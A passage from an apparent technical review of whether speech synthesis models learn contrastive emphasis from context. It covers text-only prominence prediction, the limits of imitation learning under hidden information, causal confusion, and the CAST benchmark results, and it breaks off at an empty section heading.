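The comparison puts the text at a disadvantage, however. The models saw one sentence at a time, and "I really love this place!" is easier to interpret after a complaint about the drains. The team that collected the comedy dataset had already found that the previous utterance helps to detect sarcasm. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters in its largest version, and a stronger model would probably find more in the same words. Yadavalli and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also used results on the test data to choose among their training runs, which tends to inflate the models' scores, and 690 utterances is a small sample.

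Sound adds much less information about some other properties. Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, applied a similar method to grammar. In recorded conversations, word durations alone reduced the uncertainty about a sentence's structure by up to 10.2%. Once a model had the words themselves, neither durations nor pauses reduced that uncertainty further. Some of their estimates of the extra information were negative, which is impossible for the true value and suggests that the combined models were poor at using both inputs. Still, it makes sense that a listener who has caught every word hardly needs pauses to work out the grammar, but may not know whether the speaker was joking.

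### Predicting emphasis in audiobooks

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used much stronger models to try to find the limit of predicting prominence from text alone. Their labels came from a program that combines the pitch, energy and duration of each word in the LibriTTS recordings into one score. Two fixed cut-offs divide the scores into non-prominent, prominent and very prominent. About half of the words are non-prominent, and the rest divide almost evenly between the other two levels.

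The table gives the share of words each method labelled correctly. The figure for a second reader comes from the 390 texts that more than one volunteer recorded.

| Method | Accuracy on three levels |
|---|---|
| Call every word non-prominent | 48.0% |
| Give each word its most common label | 62.0% |
| Copy another reader of the same text | 63.8% |
| Best text model | 68.8% |
| Best speech model | 84.7% |
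| Run the labelling program again | 91.4% |

Very different text models had similar results. BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, reached 68.5% after further training on the task, and the best newer models of its kind reached 68.8%. Increasing the size of the Qwen language models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a simple probe by one point. A classifier that received only a random code for each word, with no help from a language model, reached 66.6%. So most of what the text models could predict could be predicted from just the words in the sentence and their order.

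Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT-large, up to three preceding sentences, and accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. That is surprising if accents answer questions raised earlier in the conversation. However, they ran this test only on these two fairly small models, and a larger one might make better use of the chapter so far.

Part of the speech models' lead is built in, because their input was the same recording from which the labels were calculated. The best speech model was right on 58.9% of the words that every text model got wrong. It also followed the particular reading it was given. Where two people had read the same passage, it agreed with the reader in its recording on 80.3% of the words and with the other reader on 65.8%.

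The text models had no way to do that. The one based on ModernBERT-large matched one reader on 67.4% of the words and the other on 70.6%, while the two readers matched each other on only 64.2%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis infer that it predicts something like what different people's readings have in common. That is a sensible default for a text-to-speech system that has no other information, but it leaves out whatever a particular reader decided for themselves.

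### Asking the model and reading its states

All of these text models were trained on labelled words. Some developers of speech systems already skip that step and ask a large language model which words a reader would stress. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested several models this way, and none did better than simply giving each word its most common label. GPT-4o scored 59.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 60.5%.

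However, some of the information was present in Qwen3.8 27B. Prompting the model for labels gave a score of 58.6% without examples and 62.0% with 500 examples. A linear probe trained on its internal states scored 66.7%.

A probe can learn a task by itself, so a high score doesn't show that the model had computed the answers. As a check, the same probe was trained on the model's first layer, which encodes each word without its neighbours, and it scored 62.9%. The extra 3.8 points must come from what the model computes about context. Adjusting the model's answers, in case it had ranked the words correctly but misplaced the boundaries between the three levels, raised the score only from 62.0% to 62.3%.

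The prompted answers contained some information about context. For the many words that are prominent in one sentence but not in another, the model's answers closed about 63% of the gap between the context-free probe and the full one. But the prompted models relied heavily on a rule of thumb. GPT-4o marked the last word of the sentence as very prominent 81.4% of the time, while the recordings justified this only 31.9% of the time. Chomsky and Halle's Nuclear Stress Rule predicts much the same pattern for an isolated sentence.

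Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think that the prompted models describe a plausible reading, while the labels record how one narrator spoke. If so, the models may be doing a slightly different task from the one the labels test. Asking the models instead which words a reader would say longest and loudest didn't improve the results, so the mismatch isn't easy to fix by rewording the prompt. People have a related difficulty, because they mark prominent words partly by what they expect to hear. Researchers need to pool the marks of about ten untrained listeners to get reliable results.

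### What a shared ceiling proves

Text models of many sizes and designs all score just under 69% and make largely the same mistakes. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis lean towards concluding that the text contains no further information about prosody, but their own calculation leaves some doubt.

They start from how often readers agree. Suppose seven readers in ten would stress a certain word and three wouldn't. Two readers chosen at random treat the word alike with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A text model that always predicts the majority choice is right with probability 0.7. So the best text model should agree with a reader more often than another reader does, but only up to a point. If p is the probability of each label given the text, then

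Σp² ≤ max p ≤ √(Σp²)

In the example, 0.58 ≤ 0.70 ≤ 0.76. For the audiobooks, where readers agree on 63.8% of labels, the best possible text-only accuracy lies between 63.8% and 79.9%. The best model reaches 68.8%, in the lower half of that range, so the models could be missing as many as eleven points of predictable emphasis, or none. The text models did worse on short sentences than on long ones, though readers agreed just as often on both, which hints that the models are missing some.

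Noise in the labels could explain part of the shortfall. Running the labelling program again with slightly different word boundaries changes 8.6% of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis estimate that correcting for noise of this size would raise one of their text models to 71.1%, but it would also raise the upper limit, so the gap would hardly change. A larger worry is that the score may not measure what people hear, since nobody has checked it against listeners on these recordings. Checking would not be simple, because *Predicting Prosodic Prominence from Text with Pre-trained Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), which introduced the labels, points out that human annotators often disagree about prominence too.

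Older studies with hand-made labels show that readers of the same text differ in their prosody. Yoon, in *Speaker consistency in the realization of prosodic prominence*, compared five radio announcers who had read the same four news stories. On average, two announcers agreed on whether to accent a word 79.81% of the time. Two trained transcribers listening to the same recording agree about 91% of the time, so transcription errors can explain only some of the announcers' disagreement. The announcers were professionals reading the news, which presumably leaves less room for personal choice than reading a novel aloud.

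In *Pitch Accent Prediction*, Yuan, Brenier and Jurafsky compared six announcers from the same collection and found that all six agreed about whether to accent a word only 59.1% of the time. They trained a simple text classifier on one announcer, and it predicted each of the six with 80% to 86% accuracy. When they counted a prediction as correct if it matched at least one announcer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and they concluded that such classifiers had very little room left to improve. That test is generous, because either answer counted as correct on any word that divided the announcers, but it does show that most of the classifier's apparent errors were choices that a professional had also made.

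The differences between readers may not reflect differences in what they mean. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the male announcers accented 55% of the words and the female announcers 49%, which looks more like a difference in style.

The third difficulty is that prominence depends on much more than intent. It also follows the defaults that Ladd described, and words get longer at the end of a phrase. Most of a model's score comes from predicting such patterns. Calhoun (2007), in *Predicting Focus through Prominence Structure*, tested how well prominence reveals focus in telephone conversations. Annotators had marked the focused words, such as "backyard" when the speaker went on to mention the front. Labelling every word as unfocused gave 60.0% accuracy. A model that used only prosody reached 72.6%, and one that used grammar and whether the words were new or already familiar reached 74.8%.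 Combining all these features with a measure of how strongly each word stood out gave 77.4%.

Calhoun argues that listeners compare a word's prominence with what they would expect. An accent on a pronoun is good evidence of focus because pronouns rarely have one, while an accent on a noun at the end of a phrase is weak evidence because nouns in that position usually do. The audiobook labels record only how much a word stands out, so a word that carries a contrast and a word that merely ends the phrase can get the same label.

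Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's own breakdown supports the same conclusion. If the recordings helped mainly by revealing which words were given and which were new, they should have helped more with one kind than the other, but they added 23.5 points for given content words and 22.7 for new ones. Audiobook narrators also rarely have anyone to correct, and for long stretches no earlier sentence calls for a particular accent. This may be why the preceding sentences helped so little. When given contexts that do call for one, such as those Turetzky and colleagues wrote, text-only language models reliably pick the right word to accent.

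The prosody of conversation is probably harder to predict than that of novels or news. Yuan and colleagues' classifiers misclassified about 16% of words in radio news and about 24% in telephone calls. Newsreaders accented "never" every time they said it, while the telephone speakers did so a quarter of the time.

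## What the imitation objective rewards

Some accents in a recording depend on the words, some on the conversation, and some on information the system never receives. Training treats them all alike because it rewards the system for predicting what the speaker did. Whether it also rewards working out why the speaker did it depends on the information the system receives.

Let *c* be the context that the system receives, *z* the speaker's intent and *a* the behaviour, which here is the accent. A speaker in context *c* has intent *z* with probability p(z|c), and then produces *a* with probability p(a|z,c). The recordings contain *c* and *a* but not *z*. The system assigns its own probabilities, q(a|c), and training lowers its average penalty. For any one context, that average is

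−Σ p(a|c) log₂ q(a|c) = H(A | C = c) + Σ p(a|c) log₂ [p(a|c) / q(a|c)]

The first term on the right is the speakers' own unpredictability, which the system can't change. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q matches p and positive otherwise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training therefore pushes the system towards

p(a|c) = Σ p(z|c) p(a|z,c), summed over every intent *z*

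The intent appears only inside the sum. Training never compares the system's output with what a speaker meant, and a system with the right probabilities gets the best possible score however it computes them.

When the context determines the intent, as it does if the input includes the colleague's remark that the assistant booked the flight, only one term of the sum is left. The accent that best imitates the speakers is then also the one that fits the intent, and a system that ignores the remark gets a worse score.

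If the input is only the written sentence, it contains no information about the intent. If the two mistakes are equally common, the best imitator stresses "manager" half the time, regardless of which mistake somebody has made.

Most contexts give partial evidence. In the office described earlier, the assistant stresses "manager" nine times in ten. A system that knows only that the assistant is speaking does best to give that accent a probability of 0.9. If it draws accents at random from these probabilities, it will match the assistant 82% of the time, compared with 90% if it always picks the likelier accent. The training penalty is lowest when the probabilities are accurate, and whoever runs the system decides whether to draw at random or pick the likelier accent.

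The blog post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* explains that drawing an action from the mixture is equivalent to guessing the missing information and then acting as confidently as if one had observed it. A person who had missed the colleague's remark would probably ask what it was. The speakers in the recordings had heard it and didn't need to ask, so a system that imitates them doesn't learn to ask.

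### Two readings and their average

Some training methods convey a speaker's intent less well than guessing would. Suppose a speaker correcting "the assistant" says "manager" at 220 Hz and "flight" at 160 Hz, and a speaker correcting "a hotel" does the reverse. Both readings are equally common, and a speech model must predict the pitch of each word from the text alone. If it is trained to minimise the squared difference between its pitch and the speaker's, its best prediction is the average, 190 Hz on both words, so neither word stands out as the correction.

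| What the voice does | Average squared error per word | How often it fits the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Says both words at 190 Hz | 900 | never |
| Always stresses "manager" | 1,800 | half the time |
| Picks one of the two readings at random | 1,800 | half the time |
| Uses the colleague's remark | 0 | always |

No speaker in the recordings ever produced the flat reading, and it doesn't correct anyone's mistake. It still gets half the penalty of a voice that produces a real reading, because squared error penalises being 30 Hz off every time less than being 60 Hz off half the time.

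Averaging across different intonation patterns was a practical problem in speech synthesis for years. In *Using generative modelling to produce varied intonation for speech synthesis*, Hodari, Watts and King (2019) call the result "average prosody" and describe it as flatter and more boring than real speech. They point out that minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising likelihood under a bell curve of fixed width. So training by likelihood prevents averaging only if the model can put probability on two separate patterns and little on the gap between them.

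Hodari and his co-authors trained several models of pitch on 6.5 hours of children's stories read by one woman, and took the timing and sound quality from real recordings so that only the pitch would differ. One was a standard network trained on squared error. Another learned a compact code for the variation the text didn't explain, an early example of a learned style variable. When the researchers fed unusual values of this code into the model, 30 listeners judged its intonation much more varied than the standard network's, and the two models' naturalness ratings didn't differ significantly. Stretching the standard network's pitch range threefold also added variety but made the speech sound less natural.

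The listeners heard isolated sentences and rated only variety and naturalness, not whether the intonation suited a conversation. Random variation can't make it suit one. A voice that varies this way will sound lively when it says the booking sentence but still stress the wrong word half the time.

Average prosody is now mostly confined to older systems. Systems that predict tokens assign a probability to each possible token and then draw one, so they can produce one of two readings instead of a blend. They also condition each token on the earlier ones, so after stressing "manager" they can predict a low pitch for "flight". A voice that chose the pitch of each word separately would stress both words or neither in half of its attempts.

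### How much the right accent is worth

Suppose a voice already gives each of the two accents its correct probability of one half. If it learns to predict the accent from the colleague's remark, its penalty for the accent falls from one bit to zero. This is the largest possible reduction, and it is smaller if one reading is more common than the other.

An accent on "manager" affects many tokens, since it changes the word's pitch, loudness and length and flattens what comes after, but the remark still saves one bit for the whole sentence. During training, the system predicts each token from the speaker's real earlier tokens. Once these include the start of a stressed "manager", the system can predict the rest of the pattern from them, and the remark no longer improves its predictions.

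One bit is a small part of what a voice model has to predict. Its tokens come from a *codec*, the program that turns speech into codes and back again. *ZipCodec* (Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2026) presents a codec that turns every 160 milliseconds of speech into 64 symbols of two bits each, or 128 bits per step and 800 bits per second. Mimi, a codec the paper compares it with, runs at about 830 bits per second. If the booking sentence lasts two seconds, ZipCodec uses 1,600 bits for it, and the choice of accent accounts for one of them.

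That ratio makes the incentive look weaker than it is, because a bit rate measures how much room the codec sets aside, while the training penalty depends on how hard the contents are to predict. Predictability depends a great deal on the order of the codes, which simple counts of how often each code occurs ignore. By those counts there seems to be little slack, since *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) reports that codecs use their available codes almost equally often on clean speech. But *An Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Speech Codec with Plain-to-Pseudo Synergistic Vector Quantization* (Jiang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec that transmits some tokens and predicts the others from them. At 500 bits per second, its speech was about as good as that of competing codecs at 2,000. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) reports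 intelligible speech at only 192 bits per second. At that rate the accent would be one bit in 384, although speech can stay intelligible after losing its accents.

Words account for little of what the imitation objective rewards. In *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, Kamper (2026) found that the sequence of speech sounds in English audiobooks carries about 28 bits per second, as measured with a small language model. The input text already gives a text-to-speech system most of that information. Kamper adds that this is the rate of the sounds, not of the speaker's intended message, which would be far less straightforward to measure.

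Many of the remaining bits also cannot be saved. They describe breaths, room noise and accidents of timing, and they stay in the penalty whatever the system learns. The accent therefore competes only with other things the system could learn, such as how a vowel sounds or how a speaker ends a phrase. But these come up in every sentence, while a correction of somebody else's mistake may come up in one sentence in a hundred. At that rate, learning to handle the correction would save an average of 0.01 bits per sentence. An ideal learner would still learn to handle it, but an ordinary learner would probably do so late.

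Developers therefore also can't use a voice's average penalty to judge how well it captures intent. Two voices' average penalties could differ by less than a tenth of a percent even if one voice stresses the right word every time and the other does so only half the time.

### Information that only the demonstrator had

More recordings of the same kind won't help if the speakers knew something the recordings leave out. Researchers in *causal imitation learning* study this problem, mostly with vehicles and robots.

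*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a system that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drones record the cars' positions and speeds, but the drivers also watch the tail lights of the car in front, which can't be seen from above. In a simplified numerical version, each driver combines the positions with the tail light, always chooses correctly and gets a reward of 1. To an observer who can't see the light, the drivers' choices seem random. An imitator that reproduces those choices with exactly the right frequencies gets an average reward of 0.5.

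A text-to-speech system that receives only the booking sentence has the same problem, because it lacks the colleague's remark, which corresponds to the tail light. With a million more recordings, it would only learn more precisely that speakers stress "manager" half the time.

Hidden information isn't always harmful. Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when an imitator can match a demonstrator's results, given a diagram of what causes what. The imitator must be able to observe a set of variables that accounts for every connection between the action and the outcome, apart from the effects of the action itself. If the tail light affected how people drove but not how well the drive went, the system could ignore it. Much of the variation between audiobook narrators is probably like this. A voice can pick at random between two narrators' habits without losing anything a listener needs, but it will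 mislead the listener half the time if it picks between two corrections that way.

Sometimes the demonstrator's earlier behaviour reveals the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the example of airline pricing. The experts who set the fares know about seasons and events that the dataset omits, and fluctuating costs that the experts don't know about also disturb the prices. The paper shows how to separate the experts' decisions from this disturbance, provided that it adds to the price and fades after a known number of steps. The best imitator still possible takes the average of what the expert might do, weighted by what the history reveals about the missing information, which gives the 190 Hz solution again if the history reveals nothing.

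*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports much better results on harder tasks. In one of them, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The demonstrator can observe which way its body is facing. The imitator receives the robot's position, joint angles and speed, but its only direction reading comes from a compass that the wind disturbs. Ordinary imitators learn to turn according to the compass and walk into walls when the wind changes, so their success rate is close to zero. The new methods use a causal diagram to identify the compass as an input to ignore, and across all the tasks they reach about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate.

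These methods need somebody to supply the diagram, and they also let the robot practise in the simulated maze. They work because the robot's position and joint angles contain nearly enough information to replace the missing direction. The booking sentence alone contains nothing that could replace the colleague's remark.

### Treating one's own guesses as evidence

A model that has to guess can then wrongly treat its guess as an informed choice. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and what was inside each opened box, which was always a prize. It can then correctly predict that the next box the expert opens will contain a prize. When the model has to choose a box itself,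 it can only pick at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty, even though the real chance is one half.

The expert knew where the prize was, so the expert's choice is evidence of its location, but the model's own choice is not. Ortega and colleagues express this distinction with the *do-operator* from the mathematics of causation, where do(a) means that something outside the usual process set the action to *a*. The probability of a prize is 1 given *a*, but one half given do(a). They call it *self-delusion* when a model mistakenly uses the first probability in place of the second.

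A voice assistant could make the same mistake in conversation. Suppose it must correct a colleague but has lost part of the colleague's remark, so that the two possible mistakes are equally likely. It guesses and stresses "manager". The colleague sounds puzzled, and gives a reply *r* that is four times as likely if the mistake was really about what the manager booked. The assistant ought to reason that

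p(z | do(a), r) ∝ p(z) p(r | z, a)

which puts the probability of that mistake at 80%. A model trained only to predict recorded conversations will instead follow

p(z | a, r) ∝ p(z) p(a | z) p(r | z, a)

The extra factor, p(a|z), counts the accent as evidence, as if a person who knew the mistake had produced it. If such people stress the right word 19 times in 20, this factor favours the original guess by 19 to 1 and outweighs the puzzled reply. The probability that the mistake was about what the manager booked drops to 17%, and the assistant will probably make the same wrong correction again.

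Within a single sentence, the same inference is useful because it stops a voice that has stressed "manager" from also stressing "flight". It becomes a problem when someone else's response should have changed what the system does next.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling game with five levers, in which the demonstrator chose the best lever 60% of the time. The imitator saw whether each pull paid out, but not which lever was best. When it treated its own pulls as evidence of which lever was best, it settled on the right one in only one of three runs. In another, it pulled the same poor lever in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs.

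Three runs are only an illustration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar game over 2,000 steps and many settings. Under some settings, the cloned policy chose a lever at random and kept pulling it to the end, despite repeated feedback that it was wrong. A small change in how noisy the feedback was could turn success into failure. Learners trained on the results of their own actions matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information.

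According to Ortega and colleagues, the bias remains however powerful the model and however much data it has. Every action in the recordings came from somebody who knew the hidden fact, so more recordings only improve the estimate of p(a|z), the factor the system should leave out. They conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". One remedy is to let the system act during training and have an informed expert say what they would have done at each point. This can't be done with a fixed archive of recordings, and in 2021 they regarded learning from such an archive as an open problem.

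Training a model on its own outputs can help or harm, depending on whether the training data also includes the results of those outputs. Ortega and colleagues expect a model's delusions to grow stronger if developers add its text to the training data as though people had written it. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) consider retraining a model on its actions together with their results. They prove that repeating this removes the delusions in their formal setting, and they confirm the improvement in simple games. They suggest this may partly explain why further training on a language model's own answers makes it a better assistant.

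Larger language models show a related effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though every turn used the same simple arithmetic. Making the models larger didn't help. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the cause is training to predict the most likely continuation, since a long series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. The planted errors didn't affect models that reason before answering. Such models are usually trained heavily on the results of their own outputs, which would fit the proposal by Douglas and colleagues, but working through each step afresh might protect them even without that training.

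### Learning from the wrong cue

An imitator can also fail when everything it needs is in the input. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks that learn to drive from recordings. One gets a view of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard covered, and it drives better despite having less information. The first network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, but on the road it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked.

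To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and video games. The networks given this input predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But when they controlled the task themselves, they needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of networks without it, or never did. In a driving simulation that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better but had nearly twice as many collisions as one without it.

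The office recordings have this problem. The remark completely determines the accent, but the speaker's name predicts it nine times in ten. A system that learns to use the name reduces its loss by 0.53 bits, so learning to use the remark would reduce it by only another 0.47. The easy cue has removed more than half of the reward for finding the real reason for the accent. If the system then has to provide the assistant's voice in an office where people make different mistakes, it will get the accent wrong much more often.

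Researchers have disputed whether more data cures causal confusion. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that de Haan and colleagues' experiments don't involve a hidden cause, since the network can observe everything relevant. Cloning would then recover the demonstrator's behaviour, given unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent that behaviour. They blame the failures on limited data or limited models, made worse because a driver's mistakes affect what the driver sees next. They agree that a hidden cause would harm imitation even with unlimited data.

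The requirement to cover every situation is hard to meet. The office recordings meet it because the assistant sometimes stresses "flight", and enough of these exceptions will teach a system to attend to the remark. If the assistant had only ever corrected mistakes about who booked things, no number of recordings of the assistant would show whether the accent followed the name or the remark. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot that relied on irrelevant objects in the scene. Training it on more varied scenes reduced the problem. A method that learned which parts of the scene to ignore also reduced it, with much less data.

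Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call causal confusion a persistent hazard, and they prove that more data doesn't remove one form of it. They add a small correcting network to a large robot model and train it on the difference between a human operator's action and the large model's planned action. If the small network also receives the planned action as input, it can cancel that action and learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. Their theorem shows that this is mathematically equivalent to ordinary cloning, so more data doesn't restore the benefit of the large model, although with unlimited data the small network might succeed without it. Guo and colleagues therefore withhold the planned action from the small network. With two hours of human corrections, their full method raised a robot's success rate at inserting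 a plug into a socket from 10% to 53.3%.

### What a perfect imitator need not contain

Even if a system avoids all of these problems and matches p(a|c) exactly, the derivation doesn't show that it has an internal variable for the intent. The sum over *z* describes how the speakers produced the data, but the system only has to reproduce the total. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about language models. Since nobody knows what form the hidden variable takes, developers skip the sum and train a network to predict the next word directly.

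The voice that accents whichever word nobody has said yet may give the same probabilities, in every context in the training data, as a voice that works out the colleague's mistake. If so, the two get the same penalty and the objective favours neither. They would differ only in contexts that the data lack. Other features of training may favour one of them, such as the network's design or how easily the network learns each method.

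An observer also cannot infer the intents from p(a|c). An even split between two accents could come from two intents with one accent each, from a single intent and a speaker who varies at random, or from two narrators with different habits. In their airline example, Shao and colleagues can likewise identify the best imitator but not the information the experts were using. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

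## Tests that keep the sentence and change the context

A test can keep the sentence the same and change only the remark before it, to show whether a voice works out the colleague's mistake or relies on habit. If the accent then moves to a different word, the cause must be the remark or chance.

Turetzky and colleagues built 113 such pairs for their benchmark, Context-Aware Stress TTS (CAST). One sentence is "She published the essay in the winter issue". If someone has just said that, according to the editor, it ran in the spring, the accent belongs on "winter". If someone believed that she had only sent a draft, it belongs on "published". Neither word appears in either context, so a text-to-speech system can't choose between them by accenting whichever word is new. It has to relate spring to winter in the first case and a draft to publication in the second.

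GPT-5-mini wrote the sentences and remarks, and Turetzky and colleagues kept only the items on which two other language models agreed about the accent. Three people then chose the accented word in 50 of the items. At least two of them agreed on 47, and their choice matched the benchmark's label on 44 of those. Individually, they matched the labels 80% to 94% of the time. The correct accent falls at the beginning, middle and end of sentences about equally often, so a voice gains little by always accenting the last word.

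### What the voices did

CAST gives each voice three scores. *Hit* is the share of readings in which the voice stresses the right word. *Pair-Contrast* also requires it to leave the other candidate unstressed. *Pair-Correct* is the share of pairs in which the voice achieves this on both sides. Some imaginary voices show how the scores differ:

| What the voice does | Hit | Pair-Contrast | Pair-Correct |
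|---|---|---|---|
| Always stresses the same candidate | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Stresses both candidates every time | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin between the two | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the remark | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Turetzky and colleagues tested six real systems. Some received only the sentence. Others also received the remark, either as text to read aloud before the sentence or in an instruction explaining that the remark determined the emphasis. Two systems also had a condition in which markup indicated the word to stress. WhiStress, an automatic detector built on the speech recogniser Whisper, then marked the stressed words in the audio.

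| System | What it received besides the sentence | Hit | Pair-Contrast | Pair-Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro | nothing | 38.1% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Chatterbox | nothing | 23.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Chatterbox | remark, read aloud | 22.6% | 15.5% | 0% |
| CosyVoice3 | nothing | 32.3% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CosyVoice3 | remark, read aloud | 36.3% | 23.9% | 0% |
| CosyVoice3 | remark, as instruction | 32.3% | 23.0% | 0.9% |
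| CosyVoice3 | the word to stress | 52.2% | 40.3% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | remark, as instruction | 35.4% | 26.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | the word to stress | 51.8% | 43.8% | 11.5% |
| HiggsAudio V2 | remark, as instruction | 30.1% | 23.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS | nothing | 42.5% | 26.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS | remark, read aloud | 35.0% | 24.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS | remark, as instruction | 38.9% | 22.6% | 3.5% |

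Giving a speech model the remark made no measurable difference. Qwen3-TTS passed four of the 113 pairs with the remark as an instruction and three with no context. It presumably passed those three because it says a sentence slightly differently each time.

Every voice that had to work out which word to stress did worse than picking one of the two candidate words at random. Kokoro's scores suggest that the voices often stressed both candidates or neither. If Kokoro says a sentence the same way whatever came before, its scores imply that the detector registered stress on exactly one candidate in 50 of the 113 sentences, on both in 18, and on neither in 45.

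Language models that only had to name the stressed word did much better, provided they were large enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right word in 88.1% of items and got both sides right in 76.1% of pairs, which puts it within the range of the human annotators. Qwen3-4B got both sides right in 37.2% of pairs, Qwen3-1.7B in 24.8% (almost exactly the coin-toss score), and Qwen3-0.6B in only 5.3%. A capable reader can therefore infer the intended accent from the remark. But a voice built around a very small language model might fail because it doesn't understand the conversation, regardless of its speech training.

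### Choosing the accent and producing it

A voice can fail a pair because it doesn't identify which word to stress, or because it identifies the word but can't make it stand out. The condition that names the word removes the first problem. Pair-Correct then rises only to about 11%, so these voices would fail almost nine pairs in ten even if they always identified the right word.

If GPT-4o-mini-tts had picked the right word as often as Claude Haiku did, and produced it as well as it does when told which word to use, its Pair-Contrast score should have been at least 0.881 × 43.8%, or about 39%. It was 26%, so the voice has trouble with both picking the word and producing it. A developer who asked a text model for the word and passed it to the voice would fix only the first problem.

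The estimated severity of the production problem depends partly on the detector. Three listeners marked the stressed words in 50 of the synthetic recordings. Agreement among them was 0.36 (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the detector's agreement with their majority was 0.32. Turetzky and colleagues conclude that the detector disagrees with listeners no more than listeners disagree among themselves. That supports using the detector to compare systems, but its output is weak evidence of whether any particular reading was right.

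The detector does much better on people who stress words on purpose. In *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) ran it on recordings of a professional actor. It found 88% of the stressed words and was right about 88% of the words it marked. If it works about as well on synthetic speech, most of the missing accents really are missing or faint, which would also explain why the listeners disagreed. Yosha and colleagues got a similar result when they made training data with a commercial OpenAI voice. They put asterisks around the words it should stress, but only about 4,500 of the 17,000 recordings passed the detector's check.

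The scoring may also be too strict. *Toward Objective and Interpretable Prosody Evaluation in Text-to-Speech* (Chan and Kuang, 2025) argues that a sentence has a range of acceptable readings, and scores a voice by how many human speakers did the same thing at each word. A person correcting "spring" might stress "winter" and still put a light accent on "published", which Pair-Contrast would count as a failure. CAST has no human recordings to show how often this happens. However, Hit ignores the second accent, and even the voices that were given the word to stress scored only 52% on Hit.

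### A model that does move the accent

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *PROSODYLM*, where they trained a model on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks using ordinary next-token prediction. Unlike most speech models, ProsodyLM uses tokens that represent each sentence as a transcript followed by five numbers for every word, which give its speed, its loudness, and the middle, range and slope of its pitch. A separate program turns these numbers back into sound.

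Each number has 512 possible levels, so it takes nine bits to encode. The prosody of the five-word booking sentence therefore takes at most 225 bits, plus a few for pauses. The accent is easier to detect among these than as one bit among a codec's 1,600. The model also receives the words as text, which it can already process, and doesn't have to predict breaths or room noise.

To test for contrastive accents, Qian and colleagues wrote short scenes in the style of a novel. In one, Tom says that Isabella pushed the chair forcefully. Jerry, who wasn't paying attention, asks whether Tom said that she dragged it. Tom answers, "No, I said Isabella pushed the chair forcefully!" In other versions, Jerry gets Isabella's name, the chair or the manner wrong instead. They wrote four misunderstandings for each of ten sentences, making 40 scenes, which ProsodyLM read in 20 voices.

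On average, each part of the sentence had its highest pitch when Jerry had got that part wrong, and a clearly lower pitch when the correction came earlier in the sentence. English speakers do the same. ProsodyLM also slowed down by about 5% when Tom repeated himself, as people tend to, while most of the other systems sped up.

For comparison, Qian and colleagues trained two other models on the same audiobooks from the same starting point, using tokens from existing speech systems. Neither showed the full pattern, so the data and the objective were enough to produce the accent with only one way of turning sound into tokens. Far more data might still make up for less convenient tokens, since these models trained on 30,000 hours and some text-to-speech developers use millions.

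The result doesn't show that recordings alone taught the model when to correct people, because all three models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model already trained on many conversations. That model could probably have named the disputed word before any training on speech, so the audiobooks may only have had to teach it what a correction sounds like. The comparison models had the same text training and didn't benefit from it, so text training was not enough. Nobody trained a version of ProsodyLM without it to test whether it was necessary.

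The scenes are also easier than CAST's remarks. Jerry repeats Tom's sentence with one part changed, so a model can find the correction by comparing the two sentences word by word, without having learned that dragging and pushing are alternatives. A model that accented only words nobody had said yet would fail, because Tom has already said all of them, but one that accented whatever differs from the last question would be right every time.

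### What would reconcile the two results

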